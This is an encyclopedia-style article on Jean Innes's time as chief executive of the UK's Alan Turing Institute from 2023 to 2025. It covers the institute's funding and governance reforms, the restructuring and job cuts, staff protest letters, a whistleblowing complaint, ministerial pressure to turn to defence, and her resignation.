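# Jean Innes as chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute, 2023–2025

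## The institute and Innes's appointment in 2023

Jean Innes, a former Treasury official and technology executive, became chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute in July 2023 and announced in September 2025 that it was time for new leadership. The Turing, as it is usually called, is the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence. Five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, UCL and Warwick) created it in 2015 with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the state body that funds much of the country's research in those fields. It added AI to its remit in 2017, after a recommendation to the government, and has its headquarters in the British Library in London. During Innes's two years, the institute cut jobs, faced open opposition from staff, and came under public pressure from the government to turn to defence, though much of what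 she dealt with predated her appointment.

### Ownership, money and control

The Turing is legally a registered charity and a company limited by guarantee, so it has members instead of shareholders and nobody can draw a profit from it. The six founders are still the members, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024). They keep a few decisions for themselves and leave the rest to the board of trustees, who are legally responsible for the charity. The trustees set the institute's direction, approve its budget and monitor its finances. The chief executive runs the institute day to day and reports to them. Doug Gurr has chaired the board since July 2022.

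In the year to March 2024, which covers Innes's first eight months, the institute took in £45 million. Research councils supplied £20.4 million, nearly all of it from EPSRC. Research partners supplied £11.4 million, and trading and investments brought in £12.9 million. Most of the trading income came through a subsidiary that holds the institute's defence and security partnership, so much of it probably also came from the state. The institute spent £53 million and covered the difference mainly with grants it had received earlier.

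Part of this income is core funding, the grant that pays for running the institute as a whole. EPSRC awarded £10 million towards core operating costs for 2023–24 only. In April 2024 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder that EPSRC is part of, awarded £100 million over five years, the Turing's first multi-year settlement since 2015.

Alex Chalmers, an editor at the magazine *Works in Progress* and a severe critic of the institute, wrote in UnHerd (2025) that ministers choose neither the chief executive nor the chair and have no say in the institute's strategy or governance. Chalmers added that once ministers have approved UKRI's overall strategy, the law bars them from interfering in particular funding decisions. This is an opinion article, but the institute's own account of its rules supports the point about the chair, whom the trustees appoint by a supermajority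 and can remove by a simple majority. Ministers do have influence over the public money that reaches the Turing through UKRI, and over the title of national institute, which the government confers.

### Innes's career and selection

Innes studied chemistry at Imperial College, took a PhD at Cambridge and held a post-doctoral fellowship at Stanford. She then worked at the Treasury in a range of policy roles, later as a deputy director. She was there for 14 years according to London Tech Week's *Dr Jean Innes*, a speaker's biography from 2025, and 12 according to an earlier biography from the Alan Turing Institute. She next managed commercial relationships in Amazon's retail business, before becoming director of consumer data at the property website Rightmove. Her last post before the Turing was director of transformation and strategy at Faculty, an AI company, where she managed data science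 and machine learning projects for public and private clients, many of them in the built environment.

Innes came from outside academia but had a scientific background. She had trained as a researcher up to the post-doctoral stage, but neither biography lists a university post after Stanford. By contrast, the previous chief executive, Adrian Smith, was a statistician and vice-chancellor of the University of London when the Turing recruited him. Howard Covington, the chair at the time, praised Smith's "formidable academic record" in a statement carried by the Institute of Mathematical Statistics. Smith's title was "Institute Director and Chief Executive", while Innes was chief executive only, with the chief scientist, Mark Girolami, on the executive team beneath her.

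The institute announced Innes's appointment on 26 July 2023. Edinburgh's data science centre, the Bayes Centre, published a version of the announcement, *The Alan Turing Institute appoints Jean Innes as new CEO* (2023), in which Gurr pointed to "an impressive track record in applying research to real-world problems" and to the institute's new strategy. Patrick Vallance, a former Government Chief Scientific Adviser and an independent member of the appointment panel, called Innes "the outstanding candidate" and spoke of her working closely with the Turing's scientists and scientific advisory groups. Neither said who else had applied or how the panel had weighed research leadership against management.

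Vallance's remark presumed that a chief executive from business would have scientific advice to rely on, but some of that advice was missing. In 2021–22 the trustees had stood down the Scientific Advisory Board, a group of international experts meant to advise them and the executive. They intended to reconstitute it once the new strategy was out, but were still reviewing the matter in March 2024.

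Six weeks before the announcement, Tony Blair and William Hague had called for a new national AI laboratory to replace the Turing, Times Higher Education reported in *Blair and Hague urge creation of new national AI laboratory* (2023).

### The strategy Innes inherited

The Alan Turing Institute published *Turing 2.0*, with forewords by Smith and Gurr, in March 2023, four months before Innes arrived. Its central argument was that other countries could spend far more on AI, so the UK's institute had to pick a few areas and work on them from basic research through to practical use.

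To become a "grand challenge", an area had to present a significant social or economic challenge or opportunity, data science and AI had to be capable of transforming it, and the UK had to be in a position to build a lasting advantage there from unusual assets, historical strengths or distinctive capabilities. Three areas met these criteria: health, environment and sustainability, and defence and national security. Under each, the institute promised to launch at least three "missions", narrower targets that a portfolio of projects could reach. Its examples were the early diagnosis of disease, the measurement of biodiversity change, and software that defends critical national networks on its own.

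The institute applied the third test unevenly. For health, it listed patient data, medical charities and a strong research base. For the environment, it listed the Met Office, the British Antarctic Survey, the Natural History Museum and Kew. For defence, it argued instead that the UK needed to keep "a sovereign national capability", meaning technology it could control without depending on foreign suppliers. That argument was about the UK's need more than whether it was well placed to meet it. Still, the institute had made defence one of its three priorities more than two years before ministers asked it to do more defence work.

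The strategy was vaguer about what the institute would have to stop doing. The institute described the change as a gradual "evolution", kept training and public debate as two of its three overall goals, and included another line of work on digital society and policy alongside the grand challenges. It also promised a new network open to every eligible UK university, and by 2024 the network had 65 members.

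### The quinquennial review

EPSRC was already reviewing the institute when Innes took up the post. Its panel worked from May to December 2023, and EPSRC published the *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* in spring 2024. The terms of reference covered the quality of the research, the strategy, leadership and management, and what the Turing added to work that universities could do by themselves. They also asked the panel to advise on the size and form of future funding. The review covered the previous five years, so its criticisms mostly concern arrangements that Innes had no part in making.

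Nick Jennings, vice-chancellor of Loughborough University, chaired the panel. The other six outside members came from the London School of Economics, Oxford Brookes University, the industry body UK Quantum, the Department for Transport and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which supplied two. None represented a founding university, but the panel had some links to the institute's funders. The defence laboratory funds one of the Turing's research centres, and Kedar Pandya of EPSRC, another funder, advised the panel and approved its text on EPSRC's behalf.

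After interviewing about 60 people, the panel found "strong evidence" of high-quality and influential research. It singled out Project Bluebird, a partnership with the air traffic service NATS to build an AI system that could control a section of airspace in live trials, and Living with Machines, which combined the work of historians and computer scientists. It also praised the in-house team of research software engineers; *The Turing Way*, an open handbook on reproducible research; and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, a policy unit for the national security community. Foreign and industrial partners liked having a single point of contact for reaching British academics. British academics were less happy, and some told the panel that the institute competed with universities for grants or duplicated their work, though others said the opposite.

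The panel criticised governance most strongly. Under the 2015 joint venture agreement, the trustees took part in operational decisions and each could veto them. The panel reported that this had made change slow and difficult, and that it risked giving the founding universities too much weight relative to the rest of UK research. It also found the arrangement hard to justify now that the founders no longer paid towards core costs. It concluded that the structure "is now a hindrance" to the institute's national role. The headline of Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024) was harsher than the panel's own wording. UKRI's own governance auditors, working in parallel, were milder than the panel. They found a good system with room for improvement and gave it "moderate assurance".

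On money the findings were worse, and the blame was shared. The panel could not work out from the institute's documents how it had spent its core grant, and received no financial projections for the next five years. A separate audit of UKRI grants ended in an opinion of "limited assurance", for these reasons:

- Staff had not filled in timesheets consistently, so the institute could not show that the hours it charged to UKRI projects were the hours people had worked.
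- The institute had no method for calculating overheads and building costs, and used a flat rate that EPSRC had accepted as a stopgap.
- It recorded core spending when cash moved instead of when it incurred the cost, a practice that followed earlier EPSRC guidance.

UKRI responded by scrutinising the institute's final expenditure statements more closely until the institute fixed the problems. The published summary of the audit contains no finding that anyone misused money, and the institute's external auditors had given its 2022–23 accounts a clean opinion. The panel also criticised EPSRC for recently funding the institute one year at a time, which it called "detrimental" because nobody could plan a long programme without taking a serious risk.

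The panel recommended five more years of core funding, at no less than £15 million a year, on four conditions. The institute had to adopt a new constitution by the end of 2024. By March 2024 it had to explain what Turing 2.0 would do and achieve, produce an implementation plan with milestones and measures of success, and draw up a five-year financial plan. The implementation plan had to identify which existing activities would stop or change, so the funder's reviewers had asked for a list of closures before the cuts that staff later fought. The £100 million award averages £20 million a year, a third more than the panel's minimum.

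The panel expressed confidence in Innes and Gurr, who had both assured it that the institute was fully committed to Turing 2.0. It was less sure that staff and outside partners saw the strategy as clearly as Innes and Gurr did.

On 8 February 2024, early in Innes's tenure, the institute and its members adopted revised articles and a revised joint venture agreement. Each founding member may still have one trustee on the board, but it now proposes a shortlist from which the board chooses. There must be at least as many independent trustees as founders' nominees, and the independent chair has the casting vote if the board is deadlocked. In a written response to the review, Innes called this "a major step" towards a truly national institute. This constitutional change needed the founders' agreement, so they and the trustees share the credit with her. The board's membership changed more slowly.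 Five of the nine trustees in post at the end of March 2024 were professors, which suggests that the universities' nominees still outnumbered the independents for a time.

### The university partnership as the root fault

A year later Chalmers described a more basic problem than a veto. *How not to build an AI Institute*, published in Chalmers's newsletter, Chalmermagne, in March 2025, argues that EPSRC wanted a data science institute without the long-term burden of running one, handed the job to universities, and so "guaranteed that the ATI would always be less than the sum of its parts".

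Chalmers describes several ways this happened. Turing fellows kept their main academic posts elsewhere and often gave the institute no more than a couple of days a week, so it never built a research culture of its own. Each partner university appointed a liaison whose real task, in Chalmers's account, was to win it as much grant money as possible. In 2019 the five founders paid in £5 million and received £9.8 million in grants, while the newer partners paid in £8 million and received less than £4 million. Because it needed income, the institute took on commercial jobs such as forecasting demand for British Airways flights. It was also slow to take language models seriously because it was built out of the departments of senior British computer scientists, who were strong in older branches of AI and sceptical of deep learning.

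The review supports much of this. The panel also described the veto, the over-representation of the founders and the complaints from universities left outside. It urged UKRI not to use the founding model again, at the Turing or anywhere else, without understanding the implications. In the slides for *Ten years of Turing* (2025), Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge computer scientist who worked with the institute, called the original set-up "daft" and said it was both exclusive and fragmented. But he also called UKRI's partnership model "broken" and the review late and ambiguous.

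Other parts of the essay are weaker. Chalmers wrote of the founders' veto in the present tense, more than a year after the institute had changed its constitution. The essay presents the review as scathing about the quality of Turing 2.0, but the panel backed the vision and objected to the lack of a plan for carrying it out. Chalmers also counted only one reference to large language models in the strategy. That is a fair sign of how little attention they received, but the institute did name foundation models, the broader class that includes them, as a research priority. The 2019 figures show that money flowed unequally, but they do not show profit in the ordinary sense, because a university has to spend a research grant on research. Much of the testimony about culture comes from unnamed insiders, which makes it hard to check.

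The essay's best evidence is that the defence and security programme, which had its own team and agenda and the fewest academics, was the part of the institute that people in the field respected most. That fits the thesis, but the programme also had a single theme and government partners with definite problems to solve, either of which might explain its success. The panel also found excellent work on the academic side. The partnership convincingly explains why the Turing changed slowly and why other universities resented it. It is a much weaker explanation for EPSRC's one-year grants, the incomplete timesheets, and the failure of government and funders to decide what a national institute for AI should do.

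## Restructuring and staff opposition, 2023 to mid-2025

### From programmes to missions

After publishing Turing 2.0, the institute set up a transformation programme to reorganise itself around the new strategy. Its research had developed in separate programmes, such as data-centric engineering, public policy, and defence and security, each with its own projects and partners. In its 2023–24 report, the institute described this work as diffuse and "sometimes siloed", and partly blamed short-term core funding. The institute wanted to replace most of this work with a few missions, and to focus wholly on them from 2026–27, according to its *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025).

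The institute began by appointing four directors of science and innovation in January 2024, one each for health, sustainability, defence and national security, and fundamental research. The trustees had delegated the appointments to Innes and oversaw them. Turing 2.0 had also promised work on digital society and policy, but none of the four posts covered it.

During 2024–25 the institute reviewed more than 100 research projects and decided which to keep. In June 2024 the trustees had approved a policy that left all day-to-day decisions to Innes, supported by her executive team. She and her team therefore probably chose the projects, although the trustees oversaw the programme and their audit committee questioned its financial plans. In October 2024 the institute opened a redundancy consultation, which UK employers must hold if they propose to cut 20 or more jobs at one site within 90 days.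 After reviewing the research projects, it began to review its operational teams. That restructuring was still under way in December 2025, after Innes had announced her departure.

Five missions came out of this:

- Defending Critical National Infrastructure develops AI to protect power, water and transport networks. One of its tools builds imitation industrial systems, so that malware attacks them and reveals how it works.
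- Environmental Forecasting covers weather and sea ice. It supported Aardvark, a Cambridge-led system that uses a single AI model for every step of a weather forecast.
- Sustainability looks for ways to cut carbon emissions from transport, manufacturing and infrastructure.
- Cardiac Digital Twins builds computer models of individual patients' hearts, for use in diagnosis and treatment.
- AI for Physical Systems, the mission for fundamental research, speeds up large scientific simulations.

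The executive team running the programme also changed. The chief operating officer left in July 2024 and the interim finance director in December. A new chief technology officer arrived in October 2024 and left seven months later.

### Innes's case for the changes

In spring 2025 Innes told the Financial Times that the Turing, which began as a data science institute, had to modernise because of huge advances in AI. She said it had some great achievements but needed "a big strategic shift" towards a small number of problems where it could have a real-world effect. The technology news site Slashdot carried these remarks in *Alan Turing Institute Plans Revamp in Face of Criticism and Technological Change*.

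She put the point more firmly in her part of the 2024–25 annual report, where she said the "crucial lesson" of the institute's first ten years was the need to focus. She described the closures as difficult decisions and wrote that ending a project was "no reflection on the quality of the work". She also acknowledged that the year had been challenging for the organisation.

The staffing figures give her argument some support. The institute employed an average of 319 people in research and research support in 2024–25, or about three for each of the 101 projects that the Financial Times counted. Many projects also involved university researchers, but with so few of its own staff per project, the institute would plausibly struggle to bring many of them into practical use.

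Innes also presented the closures as the trustees' strategy and a condition of EPSRC's funding. The quinquennial review had asked for a list of closures, but its panel did not choose the projects or set a number of job losses. The institute's leaders made those choices and were responsible for how they treated staff while making them.

### How many projects and jobs went

Innes reported that the institute had closed, spun out or completed 78 of the projects it reviewed. The Financial Times had earlier reported that it would "shut or offload" almost a quarter of 101 projects, or about 25. The two figures may be compatible, because Innes's total includes completed projects. The institute may also have decided on more closures after the Financial Times report. Innes did not say how many of the 78 fell into each category, so the number that ended early could be about 25 or considerably more.

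She also did not say which fields had lost most. Several signs suggest it was work on ethics, public policy and responsible AI. The 2023–24 report had described an observatory on AI ethics with UNESCO, a hub for AI standards, a national survey of attitudes to AI and research on children's views of it. A year later, the institute's summary of its science programme mentioned none of these, and described digital society and policy in one sentence, as a "developing" function that would respond to demand. The later report covered research much more briefly, so a project's absence does not prove that it had closed.

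The accounts offer firmer evidence. The institute set up a fund for safe and ethical AI with donations from the Aphorism Foundation and the AI company DeepMind. Spending from this fund fell by more than two-thirds, from £395,000 in 2023–24 to £121,000 in 2024–25, while the fund still had £637,000 left. Other grants also paid for related work. The trustees also commissioned an outside review of the digital society and policy programme, the only research programme for which their report mentions one.

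*The Turing Way*, the open research handbook that the quinquennial review had praised, was due to end at the institute in 2025, according to the institute's *Equality, diversity and inclusion annual report 2023*. It had more than 1,000 community members and over 450 chapters by then. In October 2024 the institute also handed AutSPACEs, a platform where autistic people record their sensory experiences, to the charity Autistica, which had helped to develop it.

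Times Higher Education's *UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025) reports an allegation that fits this pattern. Gurr and members of the executive team allegedly told a staff meeting in September 2025 that ministers were not interested in digital society and policy. The meeting took place after Innes had resigned and ministers had demanded more defence work, so the remark cannot show why the institute closed particular projects a year earlier.

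The number of jobs lost is harder to establish. The Guardian reported in October 2024 that the redundancy consultation covered about 140 of 440 staff. Many of them kept their jobs, at least at first. In spring 2025, the Financial Times still described the institute as considering job cuts. In the year to the end of March 2025, the institute made termination payments to 13 people and set aside money for others under notice of compulsory redundancy. That money would cover about ten people at the same average payment.

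In mid-2025, the institute told about 50 people that they were at risk of redundancy. Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* (2025), an article on a charity news site, took that number from the Guardian and put the total staff at more than 400. If that total was up to date, the institute had lost fewer than 40 people, net of new hires, since the consultation began. Counting termination payments also misses people who resigned or whose contracts ran out without a payoff. The figure of 140 was not a count of jobs lost. A few dozen people had probably left by mid-2025, and there may be more departures among the 50.

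### Income, staff and the cost of restructuring

The institute's average staff numbers rose from 352 to 438 in 2023–24 and barely changed in 2024–25. That year it had 27 more people in science and innovation than the year before, and 30 fewer in the teams supporting them.

| | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | £52.5m | £44.2m | £49.0m |
| Core grant | £10.1m | £10.0m | £17.8m |
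| Core grant as share of income | 19% | 23% | 36% |
| Spending | £47.3m | £53.0m | £58.1m |
| Surplus or deficit | £5.2m surplus | £8.8m deficit | £9.2m deficit |
| Average staff | 352 | 438 | 433 |
| Staff costs | £22.6m | £29.1m | £31.5m |
| Termination payments | £5,623 (2 people) | £34,294 (9 people) | £160,437 (13 people) |

The new core grant starts at £18 million a year and rises to £22 million by 2028–29. Its average of £20 million is about 40% of the institute's 2024–25 income and about a third of its spending that year. Most of the remaining income comes from grants and contracts for particular work, and the institute cannot freely spend it on other things. Much of that money is also public. In *Financial history: The Alan Turing Institute*, a table from the Charity Commission for England and Wales, government grants and contracts make up about three-quarters of income in 2024–25.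 Government contracts alone rose from £2.9 million in 2020–21 to £12.9 million in 2024–25.

Defence accounts for much of that growth. The institute's defence subsidiary brought in £14.4 million in 2024–25, nearly 40% more than the year before. The institute was therefore earning more from defence before ministers publicly told it to in July 2025.

A five-year programme on AI for science and government ended in 2023, which partly explains why the institute cut projects and jobs just as its core grant nearly doubled. The programme brought in £9.1 million in 2022–23 but only £0.2 million in 2023–24, according to the full accounts that the Alan Turing Institute (2024) filed with the regulator. The institute's staff costs rose by £6.5 million in 2023–24. Innes arrived almost four months into that financial year, so some of the hiring must have preceded her.

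The two deficits reduced the institute's funds from £46.3 million in March 2023 to £28.3 million in March 2025, but did not cause a solvency crisis. Most of the fall came from spending income that the institute had received in earlier years and earmarked for projects. Its general fund ran a surplus of £4.8 million in 2024–25. It had £11.1 million in free reserves, above its own minimum of £9.2 million, and the auditors found no significant doubt about its survival over the following year. This supports Innes's account of the cuts as a strategic choice more than an emergency. But the trustees expected the restructuring to return the charity to surplus, so saving money was one of its purposes. Innes said much less about that in public than about focus.

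The restructuring was fairly cheap. By March 2025 the institute had spent about £930,000 from the transformation programme fund that it used to pay for restructuring. It had put aside another £166,000 for people under notice and related legal advice. Its legal fees more than tripled in 2024–25, to £658,000, and its consultancy bill quadrupled to £262,000, but it gave no reason for either increase in its accounts. It spent far more than it did on restructuring, £3.4 million over three years, on a new computer system for running the organisation.

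The institute overclaimed £838,000 from EPSRC in 2023–24, on a grant meant to help it move towards Turing 2.0, and had to repay it in September 2025. Correcting the accounts increased the 2023–24 deficit from £7.9 million to £8.8 million. The accounts do not suggest that anyone misused the money, but the overclaim came in the same year as the critical audit of UKRI grants, and Innes was in charge for most of that year.

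### The diversity letter of early 2024

All four new science directors were men. In response, more than 180 people signed an open letter to Innes, the chief operating officer Jonathan Atkins and the chief scientist Mark Girolami. The institute dates the letter to February 2024, and the Guardian reported it in March.

The signatories wrote that they did not mean to undermine the four men's achievements and looked forward to working with them, but they objected to a wider pattern. According to *Alan Turing Institute employees question commitment to diversity*, in the trade magazine Personnel Today, the leadership group the letter referred to had 13 men and six women, while the overall workforce was 47% female. The signatories asked what the institute had done to attract applicants from under-represented groups and how many women it had shortlisted. They also asked its leaders to consider whether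 everyone's voice was being heard.

Innes replied that the institute made appointments "through free and fair competition and on the basis of merit". She recognised the importance of diverse leadership and said she welcomed a conversation about what more the institute could do. Her published reply did not answer the question about shortlists, the one that could have tested her claim. An answer could have shown whether few women had applied, which would have meant the problem was mainly in recruitment, or whether many had applied and none had been chosen, in which case the selection would have needed explaining.

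The institute's diversity team then ran a project on senior leadership, trying a new way of attracting candidates for director posts, reviewing recruitment data and holding focus groups. The institute cited the letter as showing why the project mattered, and admitted to gaps in its own data. It said the team would work to carry out the project's recommendations, but did not list them.

The number of signatures equals about 41% of the institute's average staff that year. The share of employees who signed may be lower, because the institute attributed the letter to the "Turing community", which can include fellows and students who are not on its payroll. Even so, this was a large protest for an organisation of that size. It came eight months before the redundancy consultation, so staff discontent with the leadership began before the threat to jobs.

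### The no-confidence letter of December 2024

A second letter followed in December 2024, two months into the consultation. In it, 93 employees told the trustees that they had no confidence in the executive leadership and asked the board to intervene. They complained about the redundancies, the institute's lack of direction and its record on gender diversity. They also accused the executives of making poor decisions without enough transparency or accountability, and said that trust had collapsed and that stress and burnout were rising. They warned that the cuts were endangering the institute's reputation.

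They targeted the whole executive team, which Innes led, and appealed to the trustees for help. By the following September, at least one employee wanted the board replaced too. This person, who had consulted colleagues, told Times Higher Education that Innes's resignation alone would not fix the institute because some trustees and executives had been in post for years before she arrived.

The 93 signatories made up about a fifth of the staff, roughly half the number who had signed the earlier letter. A declaration of no confidence is harder to sign than a request for better recruitment, particularly when the employer is deciding which jobs to cut, so the lower number does not mean that discontent had halved. But people facing redundancy have their own reasons to oppose a restructuring, and the other four-fifths of the staff may not have agreed with them. The letter is good evidence that a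 substantial group had lost trust in the executives, but it does not establish that the executives' decisions were bad, or how much of the blame belonged to Innes personally.

Other evidence could have helped settle this. Politico reported that an internal review at the institute had reached conclusions similar to the letter's. The review would be stronger evidence than the letter if it also drew on interviews with people who had not signed. The institute also surveyed its staff, and the trustees received an analysis of the surveys, but the annual reports do not include the results.

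The trustees did not intervene as the signatories wanted. In their annual report, they listed "continued support for, and constructive challenge of" the executive team among their main decisions and did not mention the letter. They said they had responded to the strains of reorganisation with regular communications, staff surveys and reminders about support services. These measures might have helped with stress, but they did not address the complaint about accountability.

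Staff also took concerns to EPSRC in December 2024. In September 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked for the government's view of EPSRC's reported response on openness about the institute's finances, its duty of care, and protection for staff who spoke up about its leadership. Patrick Vallance, by then a minister in the Lords, had sat on the panel that chose Innes. In his answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025), he said that UKRI had not investigated the anonymous complaint because the institute was an independent body responsible for handling complaints about itself. UKRI had passed the complaint to the institute's whistleblowing team and later received the response to an independent review. Vallance did not say what the review had found, or whether the government thought UKRI had acted properly.

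The institute told Civil Society in August 2025 that an independent investigation of the complaint to UKRI had found no concerns. This is hard to reconcile with the internal review that Politico described, unless the two covered different questions. Under the institute's usual procedure, the trustees' audit and risk committee discusses the results of such investigations with members of the executive team. Executives could therefore take part in discussing the findings on a complaint about themselves. In 2025, staff took their case to the Charity Commission.

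## The defence demand, the whistleblowing complaint and the resignation, July to September 2025

### Kyle's July letter

In early July 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wrote to Gurr and told the institute to put defence, national security and sovereign capabilities first. Politico first reported the letter, and the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* quoted Kyle's statement that the institute should "build on its existing strengths, and reform itself further".

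Kyle did not tell the institute to close its health and environment research, but he left some room for argument about how far it should change. He wanted defence and national security projects to form "a core" of the institute's activities, according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank*. He wrote that its other work "would need to be reoriented to support this renewed focus" and to strengthen the UK's own AI capabilities, according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*. The institute could argue that a British weather model was a sovereign capability, but it would have had a harder time arguing this for computer models of patients' hearts.

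Before the letter, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, had committed the UK to NATO's target of spending 5% of national income on defence and security by 2035, and a government defence review had called for a rapid shift towards autonomous systems and AI. The BBC asked Downing Street whether money for the Turing would now count towards the target. Downing Street left the possibility open, replying that the security part of the target would include investment in the resilience of society.

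Kyle also wanted different leaders. He wrote that the executive team should have "a relevant background and sector knowledge to lead this transition", according to *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence* (Villegas, 2025), an article in the Scottish politics magazine Holyrood. Innes led that team, and her published biographies list no defence post, so she was poorly placed to meet his requirement. Kyle had no power to dismiss her, because the trustees appoint the chief executive, and he acknowledged that the institute was independent. He justified intervening by citing the institute's reliance on public money, which he said had to deliver value for taxpayers.

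### A funding review or a threat to withdraw funding

On money, Kyle made promises as well as demands:

- The institute should keep getting the money it needed "to implement reforms and deliver Turing 2.0".
- For three years, the government would keep research funding from defence and national security at its current level. It would also place more of its own defence and security staff inside the institute and supply it with new research problems.
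- The government might review the institute's "longer-term funding arrangement" in 2026, and further investment would depend on "delivery of the vision" in the letter.
- The reforms "should lead to reduced dependency" on government funding from 2026–27, as Civil Society reported.

Kyle did not say in any of these that he would withdraw the £100 million. But he raised the prospect of reopening a five-year settlement about two years in, and he made later funding depend on whether the institute did as he asked. Staff could reasonably read that as a threat. In July the BBC reported the conditions much as Kyle had written them, but in August its *Staff fear UK's Turing AI Institute at risk of collapse* reported that he had "threatened to withdraw its funding". Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025) was more careful and attributed that claim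 to employees. Kyle probably could not have cancelled the grant by himself, since UKRI awarded it and, according to Chalmers, the law bars ministers from interfering in particular funding decisions.

Some of Kyle's terms were hard to reconcile. He asked for more defence work but offered only to maintain existing defence and security funding, so the institute would have to pay for much of the expansion from its core grant or private sources. He also wanted the institute to depend less on government while steering it towards a field where the government was its main customer. He may have meant only that it should rely less on the core grant, which would make more sense.

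A spokesperson for the institute welcomed "the recognition of our critical role" and said its missions already supported the UK's sovereign AI capabilities, including in defence.

Helen Margetts and Cosmina Dorobantu, two of the institute's best-known researchers, left that month. They had long run a programme, described by the BBC as successful, that helped the public sector use AI. The BBC did not report why they left, but public policy had already lost standing at the institute under Turing 2.0, and Kyle's priorities made it unlikely to regain it.

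### The complaint to the Charity Commission

In August a group of current staff complained anonymously to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They listed eight concerns, according to the Guardian's *Staff at UK’s top AI institute complain to watchdog* (2025), published on 10 August. They emailed a copy to the BBC and said they were anonymous "due to a well-founded fear of retaliation". Neither outlet reported how many people took part, so the group's size can't be compared with that of the 93 who had signed the no-confidence letter.

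Most of the allegations concerned the trustees. The complainants alleged that the board had failed in core legal duties, such as giving strategic direction and ensuring accountability, and had not acted on the no-confidence letter. They said it had also not properly overseen senior appointments or a series of senior departures under Innes. They described an internal culture of "fear, exclusion, and defensiveness".

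The BBC summarised another allegation as misuse of public funds, but the words it quoted from the complaint were milder: "spending decisions that lack transparency, measurable outcomes, and evidence of trustee oversight". An organisation can spend and account for money badly without misusing it. The milder charge has some support. EPSRC's review panel had been unable to work out how the institute spent its core grant, and UKRI's auditors had given only limited assurance over its grants. But the panel and the UKRI auditors were both outside checks, and the institute's own external auditors examined its accounts every year, so the complainants went too far in claiming that nobody inside or outside the institute had held it to account for its spending.

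The complainants also warned that the government might withdraw the £100 million and that the institute could then collapse. They cited concerns that unnamed industry partners had raised privately, and said Kyle's letter had caused "a crisis in governance". Losing the core grant would have been serious, but Kyle had promised money for the reforms, and the institute had free reserves above its own minimum. It would have been in danger of collapse only if the government or UKRI had gone much further than either had said it would.

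The complainants cited Kyle's intervention and the no-confidence letter as evidence that the institute had lost credibility. Kyle's view was independent of theirs, so it carries some weight, but he wanted new leaders to turn the institute towards defence, while the complainants wanted them mainly because of how it was run. The no-confidence letter is weaker evidence, because some of the complainants may also have signed it.

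In UnHerd on 14 August, Chalmers agreed that the institute was close to collapse but described its critics on the staff as people aggrieved that their projects had been cut, which had put their jobs at risk. That may well be true of some of them, but it does not settle whether the allegations were true, and people who lose projects in a restructuring are also well placed to see how it was run.

The institute said that the Commission had not contacted it and that it had not seen the complaint. It also pointed to the investigation that had found no concerns in the earlier complaint to UKRI. But that complaint dated from 2024, so it could not have covered Kyle's letter or the departures of summer 2025. In October Gurr made a broader claim in the BBC's *Turing AI Institute boss denies accusations of 'toxic internal culture'*, saying that a third party had independently investigated every concern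 and that "we've not found any substance". He did not name the third party, which makes the claim hard to check.

The Commission first declined to confirm that it had received a complaint, to protect any whistleblowers. Within days it said it was assessing concerns about the institute to decide whether it had a role. It stressed that it had not opened a statutory inquiry, its most serious kind of investigation, according to Charity Times' *Charity Commission considers complaint from Alan Turing Institute whistleblowers*. By 5 September it had opened a compliance case, according to Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025). A compliance case is a lesser step, in which the regulator takes up concerns with a charity without having found any wrongdoing.

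### The August response

Innes and Gurr published their reply to Kyle on 15 August. They confirmed that the institute would "step up" its work on defence, national security and sovereign capabilities, and called it "our duty" to help protect the country. They had already set up a working group of government officials and senior Turing staff, which had chosen some initial areas of work, according to the technology news site The Stack.

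Innes and Gurr conceded a good deal on research. They wrote that work on health and the environment would continue where it "can support the government's missions" and the interests of private and philanthropic funders. Turing 2.0 had made these two fields equal to defence, but now they had to fit ministers' priorities. Innes and Gurr did not say what would happen to a project that private funders wanted and ministers did not. Times Higher Education reported that, at a meeting after Innes resigned, Gurr and other executives told staff that health and environment work might continue with money from outside government, and then that the institute had to focus on the government's priorities.

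Innes and Gurr conceded much less on leadership. Kyle had asked for executives who knew the sector. The pair offered stronger relationships with the defence and security communities "at executive and board level", which could have meant appointing new people or only meeting more often. They announced no change in the management team, though both Kyle and the complainants had asked for one.

They also acknowledged that recent months had been "challenging" for staff, according to the BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus*, and warned that more people would lose their jobs or not have their contracts renewed. They affirmed their commitment to honesty and openness and linked to the institute's whistleblowing guidelines, but did not respond directly to the allegations about a culture of retaliation. The complainants, who were still anonymous, called the response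 "performative".

In April, three months before Kyle's letter, the chief scientist, Mark Girolami, had said that only 22 of the institute's 104 projects would go forward, according to the BBC. Some coverage nevertheless overstated the letter's role in the cuts. The Stack presented the closure of a "significant" number of projects as a result of the new direction, and Computer Weekly later did the same with the 78 projects that the institute had closed, spun out or completed. The letter could still have affected how the institute used the money it saved, which a spokesperson said it would reinvest in its new priorities.

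In August the Guardian named some of the projects the institute planned to close. They covered the detection of online harms, inequality and affordability in housing, the effect of policies such as lockdowns on health inequality, and social bias in AI outputs. The institute was also pausing studies of AI's effect on human rights and democracy and of a global approach to AI ethics. This list is the clearest evidence that the restructuring fell heavily on social and ethical research, and it helps explain the thin coverage of such work in the institute's annual report.

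### The resignation

Innes resigned on 27 August, twelve days after publishing the reply to Kyle, according to the list of executives in the Alan Turing Institute's 2024–25 report. The institute announced her resignation on 4 September.

In her statement, Innes called it "a great honour" to have led the institute, put a new strategy into practice and overseen its transformation. "With that work concluding, and a new chapter starting", she said, it was the right time for new leadership. She did not mention Kyle or the complaint in the statement, which appeared in the BBC's *Head of UK's Turing AI Institute resigns after funding threat*. Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025) reported that she would stay until the transformation programme finished later in the year. UKTN (2025) gave the date as the end of 2025, by which time the institute hoped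 to have found a successor.

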